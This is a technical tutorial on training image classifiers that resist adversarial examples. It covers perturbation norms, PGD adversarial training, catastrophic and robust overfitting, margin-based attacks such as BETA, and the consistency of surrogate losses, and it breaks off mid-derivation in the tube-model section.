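# Training classifiers to resist adversarial examples with margin and neighbourhood objectives

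## Define the perturbations the classifier must withstand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network puts the altered photograph in another class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the same network no longer labels "Panda". The most common defence is adversarial training, which searches around each training input for a harmful change and trains the network on the result. Other methods push the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) away from each input, or constrain the network's outputs over the whole region around it. All of these methods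 require specifying in advance which changes the classifier must withstand.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen class. On every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked for each image they tried. Random changes did far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

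Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why a classifier can withstand random noise but fail under attack. Suppose a linear score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. An attacker who may move every input by $\epsilon$ can move each one in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of $\epsilon m n$. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and weights of equal size, the attacker shifts the score by $3072\,\epsilon m$, while a random change typically shifts it by about $55\,\epsilon m$. Good behaviour under random noise is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour under attack, and the requirement has to concern the worst change.

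### The requirement

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the list of scores, or logits, that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the classes for input $x$; the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Let $\mathcal S$ be the perturbation set, meaning all the changes $\delta$ that the classifier must withstand. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write the quantity to minimise as an expected worst-case error:

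$$R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbf 1\{\arg\max_k f_\theta(x+\delta)_k\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a single misclassified point anywhere in the set makes the input count as an error. The formula does not depend on what the attacker knows or how the attacker searches.

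$\mathcal S$ usually contains every change $\delta$ whose norm is at most a radius $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius lets each pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of the others. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an $\ell_2$ radius limits the changes to all coordinates jointly.

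Most published results use a few fixed settings, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the radius is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, it is 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The denominator is 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is rescaled to the range 0 to 1 before it reaches the network. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to eight levels.

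The two CIFAR-10 perturbation sets overlap, but neither contains the other, so a result in one norm is by itself weak evidence about the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, well outside the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ radius but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

The radius should be small enough that the true class stays the same everywhere in the set. Croce and colleagues use radii that earlier researchers chose with this aim. A much larger radius makes the task meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Even 8/255 seems slightly too generous. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment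 Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy is near 90% and that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images, so a classifier with a perfect score at this radius would agree with some labels that people reject.

A small norm ball also excludes many changes, such as rotations and colour shifts. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems the right way to interpret every result measured in these settings.

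### Adversarial training and one PGD step

Gradient methods cannot minimise $R(\theta)$ directly. The error indicator is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero or undefined and gives no direction in which to improve. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function in place of the count of errors. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

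$$L(\theta,x,y)=-f_\theta(x)_y+\log\sum_k e^{f_\theta(x)_k}$$

A misclassified input has a correct-class probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore an upper bound on the error indicator, and minimising it lowers a bound on the error. This bound does not guarantee that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will cause an error, because Robey and colleagues show that the loss can rise without one.

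With the surrogate in place the requirement becomes the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. If the true inner maximum for an input is below $\log 2$, the correct class keeps more than half the probability throughout the set, so no allowed change to that input can cause an error. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so adversarial training uses the highest loss an attack has found instead.

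That attack is normally projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ set, each of its steps is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta^t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ returns the result to the nearest point of the perturbation set. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. For each image in a batch, draw a random starting change $\delta^0$ inside the set.
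2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, then clip. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=2/255$, a value that already stands at +7/255 moves to +9/255 and clipping brings it back to +8/255. A pixel that began at 250/255 can rise by only 5/255, because the result must still be a valid image.
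4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Hold the final $\delta$ fixed, compute the loss at $x+\delta$, and update the parameters to reduce it.

In an $\ell_2$ set, the attack moves along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any change longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Ten steps have since become common, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration then requires nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

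Step 5 does not obviously work, because the worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$ and the update ignores that dependence. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, its gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the maximum. In practice, common network components have kinks, so the loss is not continuously differentiable, and PGD returns only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily. This supports the procedure as a way to lower the loss at the points PGD finds, but does not show what happens at the points it misses.

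### Logit margin and input margin

Two quantities are called the "margin". The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The input margin is the distance, in a stated norm, from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. The size of the smallest perturbation that Szegedy and colleagues searched for is an early version of the input margin.

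The two can differ in a classifier with two input features. Suppose the positive class has the score $w\cdot x$ with $w=(2,-1)$, and the negative class has the score 0. The input $x=(1,\,0.5)$, whose correct class is positive, then has a logit margin of $2\times1-1\times0.5=1.5$.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$ lowers the score most by decreasing the first coordinate and increasing the second, each by $\epsilon$. The score then falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $3\epsilon$. At radius 0.2, the worst point is $(0.8,\,0.7)$ and its score is $1.5-0.6=0.9$, so the classifier is correct at every point in the set. The score reaches zero at radius $1.5/3=0.5$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary. In $\ell_2$, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction $-w$, and the distance is $1.5/\sqrt5\approx0.67$.

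Multiplying $w$ by 10 raises the logit margin from 1.5 to 15 but leaves the boundary, both distances and every prediction unchanged. Yet the cross-entropy at the worst point within radius 0.2 falls from about 0.34 to about 0.0001, so adversarial loss could drop steeply during training with no gain in robustness. The effect reverses at a radius of 0.6, where the attacker can change the prediction. The worst score falls from −0.3 to −3, and the loss goes up.

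Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all of a deep network's logits by a positive constant also leaves every decision unchanged but changes the cross-entropy and its gradients. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the gradients had vanished in almost every coordinate, which made PGD ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. The logit margin takes one evaluation of the network, but deep networks have no simple formula for the input margin. Finding it requires a search, which may stop at a misclassified point that isn't the nearest one.

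### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that the prediction is right throughout the perturbation set. The requirement concerns true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs with no error anywhere in the set. Neither accuracy under an attack nor certified accuracy gives this share exactly. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones.

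The measurements do bracket it, provided they use the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set. A proved input has no error in the set, so it belongs to the truly robust inputs. A truly robust input survives every attack, since there is nothing to find. Hence

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy under an attack}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, 560 remain correct under an attack, and a proof guarantees robustness for 400. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 56%, because we don't know whether the 160 images that withstood the attack but lack a proof are robust. For the linear classifier above, the two bounds are equal because the attack finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly, so the same calculation also proves which images are robust.

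Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight it is depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy, scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an undiscovered stronger attack may always lower the figure. The lower bound can be loose too, because proofs often understate robustness by a wide margin, particularly for networks not trained for certification.

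Without any defence the usual result is total failure. An ordinarily trained network in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy, both at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and at 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of 186 defended models under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings:

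| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of the CIFAR task with 100 classes. The most robust of the 98 models in the top row has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

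### Three demands on the classifier

A training objective can require the classifier to be correct at the worst point an attack finds. Adversarial training, for example, runs an attack within a fixed radius and lowers the loss at the point the attack returns. An objective can also require correctness throughout a region, which is what $R(\theta)$ measures and a certificate proves. It must then control the classifier even at points no attack has tried. A third kind of objective sets no radius in advance and enlarges the input margin itself, so that the classifier stays correct as far from the input as possible.

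For a norm ball, the last two demands both depend on the margin, because an input whose margin exceeds $\epsilon$ is safe throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$. They differ in whether they reward a margin larger than $\epsilon$. In the linear example, changing $w=(2,-1)$ to $w=(2,0)$ increases the $\ell_\infty$ distance from $(1,\,0.5)$ to the boundary from 0.5 to 1. Both classifiers are right at every point within radius 0.2 of that input, so counting errors within that radius does not distinguish them.

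## Check that the training attack finds the errors

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point its attack returns. This helps only if the attack finds points where the classifier is wrong or nearly wrong. An attack can miss them because its search is too weak, or because it maximises a quantity that doesn't track errors.

Robey and colleagues report an extreme case of a weak search. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at radius 8/255. At the end of training, the network classified 94.22% of test images correctly under the same attack. It classified 1.62% correctly under 40 steps of PGD and 0.00% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

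The 94.22% accuracy under attack is suspicious even without the other attacks, because the network's clean accuracy was only 75.43%. An attacker who is allowed to leave images unchanged can always keep accuracy at or below the clean figure. If accuracy rises under an attack, the attack is making images easier to classify.

### Catastrophic overfitting

This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full radius, so it always lands on a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ set. If the loss is close to linear across the set, that corner is near the worst point. But training controls the loss only at the corner, and can lower it there by bending the loss surface between the original input and the corner.

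Suppose the logit margin along the attack direction is $1-6t+6t^2$, where $t=0$ is the original image and $t=1$ is the full radius of 8/255. The margin falls at first, so the gradient points the attack in this direction. FGSM steps straight to $t=1$, where the margin is back at 1, so it finds no error. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches $t=0.25$ after one step, where the margin is −0.125 and the classifier is wrong. Training on the FGSM point does not push the network to remove this dip in the margin.

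Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, ran FGSM training on CIFAR-10 three times and saved the network every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in every run. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pushed images in a harmful direction and the network was in effect training on clean images.

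In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. An epoch has nearly 400 batches at the usual batch size of 128, so a log with one entry per epoch can easily miss this warning. A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the network collapsed. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients misdirect attacks and make it look more robust than it is.

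*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign. Before the collapse, a few training examples have a lower loss after the attack than before it. Counting them requires evaluating the network once more on the clean batch.

It is less clear why training does not recover. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value. Lowering the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network reacts to a planted trigger pattern, and treats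 the one-step perturbation as the trigger. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible, since they concern the weights, the perturbation and the features respectively.

### Remedies for the collapse

The simplest remedy is a multi-step attack, but people train with one step because it takes less computation. *SORA* (2026) sorts the faster remedies into random noise before the step, penalties added to the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on one ResNet-18, with 100 epochs, three random seeds and no extra data. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow,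 with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Change to one-step training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | None | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Random start from a wider range | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| N-AAER | Penalty on examples whose loss falls under attack | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 31 min |
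| GradAlign | Penalty when gradients at nearby points disagree | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| ELLE | Penalty on departures from a locally linear loss | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 min |
| NuAT | Penalty on output changes near the input | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 min |
| PGD-AT-WA | Multi-step attack, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |

NuAT comes within half a point of multi-step training in about 40% of the time. N-FGSM needs no extra compute and closes most of the gap. GradAlign also works, but it uses up most of the time saved. The 37.28% for plain FGSM comes from a checkpoint from before the collapse, so it doesn't measure the network at the end of training.

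The spread in ELLE's results is a reason for caution about selecting checkpoints by PGD accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its three runs had a mean accuracy of 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, which fits two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 10-step PGD, the same three networks averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46, so each scored above 45%. One network apparently passed the PGD check used to select it but failed almost completely under AutoAttack.

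After each epoch, Pan's own remedy measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set threshold from its best value, the remedy replaces the weights with their running average. Pan added this rule to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the rule averaged 50.45% over four seeds, level with multi-step training. The rule fails on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. It also works only if 10-step PGD reveals the drop, and the ELLE result suggests that it may not.

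### When the attack maximises the wrong quantity

A strong search can also miss errors, because PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, and raising cross-entropy does not always cause an error. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible classifier outputs, shown below for ten classes.

| Perturbed output | Correct class | Other classes | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.11 | One at 0.09, eight at 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
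| Split between two classes | 0.49 | One at 0.51, eight at 0 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the nearly uniform output, which is still classified correctly, and so misses the error. Minimising the logit margin finds the error because the split output has a negative margin and the nearly uniform one does not.

More classes leave more room for this confusion. With $K$ classes, the correct class can be predicted with a probability barely above $1/K$, so a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. A wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy as low as about 0.69. Between these values, the loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is right. With two classes, $\log K$ is also 0.69, so this range disappears, and the same perturbation maximises cross-entropy and minimises the margin.

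The problem remains even if the attacker finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. In another example from Robey and colleagues, a linear classifier with inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ gives class A the score $-x_2$, class B the score $-x_1$ and class C the score $x_1$. At the input $(0,-1)$ the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and A is correct. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it equals 0.97, but the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still A. If the attacker instead moves diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, the scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier wrongly predicts C, with a cross-entropy of only 0.92. Moving straight up raises the loss more because it reduces A's lead over both B and C, but neither score overtakes A's.

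In the exact min-max problem, a maximum cross-entropy below $\log 2$ rules out errors throughout the set, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that training on cross-entropy attacks carries no guarantee of better robustness. The cross-entropy at the point with the worst margin gives the same guarantee and is never larger than the maximum. The reasons to use a margin attack are that it gives this tighter bound and supplies actual errors for training when they exist.

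### BETA: one attack for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the defender different objectives. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, $f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$. Training with it is called BETA-AT. For each training image:

1. Set up a separate perturbation $\delta_j$ for every wrong class $j$, which makes nine for CIFAR-10.
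2. Take a gradient step on each $\delta_j$ to raise the score of class $j$ relative to the correct class, then return it to the perturbation set. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Compare the nine results and keep the perturbation with the largest score difference.
4. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy at that perturbed image and update the network to reduce it.

If step 2 found the true maximum for every class, a positive difference in step 3 would mean that an allowed perturbation causes an error, and a difference of zero or less would prove that none does. Gradient steps on a deep network aren't guaranteed to find that maximum, so BETA can miss errors like any other attack.

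Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested two checkpoints of each network, the one that performed best on held-out images and the last one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean, last | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.43 | 42.66 | 1.62 | 41.56 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
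| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 86.67 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 81.72 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA-AT and PGD training have nearly the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. At the last checkpoint, BETA-AT has 44.12% and PGD training has 42.62%. BETA-AT therefore helps mostly at the end of training, and someone who keeps the best checkpoint gains little from it.

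At the last PGD checkpoint, accuracy is 42.62% under APGD but 39.45% under 40-step PGD, even though APGD is meant to be the stronger attack. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is closer to the true value, and the APGD column understates how far this network declined. Taking the lowest result from any attack in the test, PGD training falls from 43.64% at its best checkpoint to 39.45% at its last, while 10-step BETA-AT falls from 44.32% to 44.12%. Each figure has a sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 test images, so the gap between the two methods at their best checkpoints could be due to sampling, but the gap at their last checkpoints is too large for that. The published figures also don't include the spread across training runs.

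With ten steps for each of nine wrong classes, BETA-AT needs 90 gradient computations per image, where PGD needs 10. It would need 990 on CIFAR-100 and 9,990 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Robey and colleagues ran PGD training with at most 20 steps, fewer than half of the 45 in their shortest version of BETA-AT, so any advantage BETA-AT has in their comparison could come from a better target or from a longer search.

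The evidence for attacking the margin is stronger for testing than for training, where it comes from one small network on one ten-class dataset. In tests on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30-step BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. A targeted version of APGD did equally well with the same number of steps, so the result supports attacking one wrong class at a time more than it supports BETA in particular.

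### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

The PGD-trained network's decline between its best and last checkpoints is called robust overfitting. In Robey and colleagues' run, accuracy on attacked test images jumped after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then fell for the rest of training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that the loss on attacked training images typically keeps falling during this decline. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is sudden, and the training attack itself stops working.

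Robey and colleagues blame surrogate mismatch, arguing that PGD training optimises the wrong quantity. They point out that BETA-AT nearly removes the decline, though the 20-step version still lost 1.3 points under 10-step PGD. But mismatch affects the attack on training and test images alike, so by itself it doesn't explain why robustness keeps improving on training images while declining on test images.

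Other explanations start from that difference. One is a shortage of data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work that found that robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification. The 2025 paper also finds robust overfitting in a training method that lets the adversary shift the whole data distribution, and attributes it to a failure to account for sampling error. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed the test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The network still classified them correctly without an attack, but had lost the robust margin around them, probably because it had fitted noise in the training images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* again points to the loss of features that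 classes share.

Memorised noise fits the evidence better than mismatch does, because it would produce a gap between training and test images. BETA-AT may help for a related reason, such as making the training images harder to memorise. A two-class problem could test whether mismatch causes the overfitting, because attacks on the margin and on cross-entropy coincide there. If PGD training still overfits, mismatch cannot be the cause.

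In practice, the main protection is to choose the checkpoint on held-out data:

1. Set aside some training images before training starts. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between epochs mean little.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with at least 10 steps of PGD and save the network if it has the highest accuracy so far.
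3. Before accepting the saved network, run a margin-based attack or AutoAttack on the same images. This would catch a failure like the ELLE run.
4. Use the test images only for the final report, since choosing on them would inflate the result.

In Pan and Yao's comparison, averaging the weights during PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and added about 1% to the training time. Both figures come from checkpoints chosen on held-out images, so avoiding a bad last epoch doesn't explain the whole gain. The gain is also far larger than any from BETA-AT at the best checkpoint, although the two experiments used different training settings.

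### Which surrogate losses can replace the error

Even with a perfect attack, minimising the surrogate loss may not minimise the error. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if every sequence of classifiers that drives the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error to its minimum. The theorems concern two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, where the sign of a score $f(x)$ gives the prediction and the loss is a decreasing function $\phi$ of $yf(x)$. BETA and a cross-entropy attack coincide for two classes, so BETA cannot repair a failure of consistency there.

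Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ <\ \phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss at a point where both labels are equally likely. The condition requires that some nonzero score has a lower expected loss there than a score of zero. Every convex loss fails it, including two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, for which the best score is zero. With such a loss, a classifier whose scores are near zero can be close to the lowest possible loss, even though tiny differences in score decide its predictions.

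In their counterexample, both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker's radius is large enough to move any point of the ball to any other. A classifier that always predicts the negative class is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. A second classifier has score +0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can move any input to a point with the wrong sign, so this classifier's worst-case error is 100%. Yet its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693.

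The example also contradicts an earlier claim by the same two authors. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) stated that any loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if the data have a probability density. The example meets that condition, because the uniform distribution on a ball has a density.

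The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,\,0))$, satisfies the condition. It falls from 1 to 0 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to $\rho$. With $\rho=1$, the bad classifier described above has a worst-case loss of 1, while a classifier that always answers −1 has a worst-case loss of 0.5. Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the gap between a classifier's worst-case error and the optimal worst-case error is at most the corresponding gap for the $\rho$-margin loss. However, the loss is flat for every misclassified point, so gradient training gets no signal from the points it most needs to correct.

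These results let the classifier be any measurable function. Consistency is harder to guarantee when the classifier must come from a restricted family. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for families such as linear models and one-layer networks under $\ell_2$ perturbations. They also proved that a $\rho$-margin loss is consistent for linear models if some classifier in the family attains the minimum of the surrogate.

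Convex losses can still be consistent for particular distributions. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is unique in a certain sense. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines this uniqueness using the set of inputs each classifier labels positive. For any two optimal classifiers, every set that contains the intersection of their positive sets and lies within the union must also be optimal. The optimal classifier in the ball example is not unique in this sense, because "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal but the classifier that labels only the centre positive is not. The 2025 paper also extends the theory from limits to bounds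 on the excess error that a given excess surrogate loss allows.

The most relevant case for image classification may be the one where the perturbation sets of differently labelled images never overlap, so that some classifier is right throughout all of them. The worst-case cross-entropy can then approach zero, and the worst-case error approaches zero with it, so cross-entropy is consistent without any further condition. Consistency can fail only when some inputs have an uncertain label somewhere within the radius, and the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that such inputs are a minority on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the theorems covers a finite training set or an attack that stops short of the maximum, so they cannot explain why FGSM training fails or why PGD training declines after its best checkpoint.

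## Check how much of the input space the training examples cover

Even if the training attack is perfect and the network correctly classifies every point within the radius of every training input, this does not guarantee that it meets the requirement, which covers inputs from the whole data distribution. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in some pixel, so a new photograph usually lies outside the balls around all the training inputs. Whether the network resists attacks on the new photograph depends on how closely the training inputs are packed and how well the network generalises beyond them.

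### The tube model

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) treats each class as a surface of low dimension $k$ inside an input space of much higher dimension $d$, on the idea that real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The codimension, $d-k$, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface.

The attacker may start anywhere on a class's surface and move by up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must therefore correctly classify every point in a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around each surface. This tube extends in all $d$ dimensions, even though the surface is thin.

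The ideal boundary consists of the points that are equally far from the two nearest classes. Let $r$ be the shortest distance from any surface to this boundary. If $\epsilon<r$, a classifier with this boundary correctly classifies every point in every tube. The ideal boundary depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the best $\ell_\infty$ boundary comes so close to the inner sphere that its $\ell_2$ margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. A classifier that is as robust as possible in $\ell_\infty$ can therefore be weak in $\ell_2$.

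### Theorem 2: balls can need exponentially more samples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a learner that is correct within distance $r$ of every training input and may give any output elsewhere. This assumption favours adversarial training, because $r$ is larger than the tube radius $\epsilon$. In $\ell_2$, balls of radius $\epsilon$ cannot cover the tube around a flat surface, because at distance $\epsilon$ from the surface they reach only the points directly above a sample.

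Their Theorem 2 states that, for some arrangement of the classes, the nearest-neighbour classifier labels every point in the tubes correctly with exponentially fewer samples than this learner needs. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example.

The proof uses two parallel flat sheets of dimension $k$, two units apart, so $r=1$. Take a point at height $\epsilon$ above one sheet, and let $\delta$ be the distance along the sheet to the nearest sample. By Pythagoras, the point is $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\delta^2}$ from that sample. The ball learner is sure to be right only if this distance is at most 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs only that no sample of the other class is closer, and the other sheet is $2-\epsilon$ away. The two conditions become

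$$\delta_{\text{ball}}\le\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2},\qquad \delta_{\text{nn}}\le 2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$$

The number of samples needed to come within $\delta$ of every point on a $k$-dimensional sheet grows like $1/\delta^k$. The ratio of the two sample counts is therefore about

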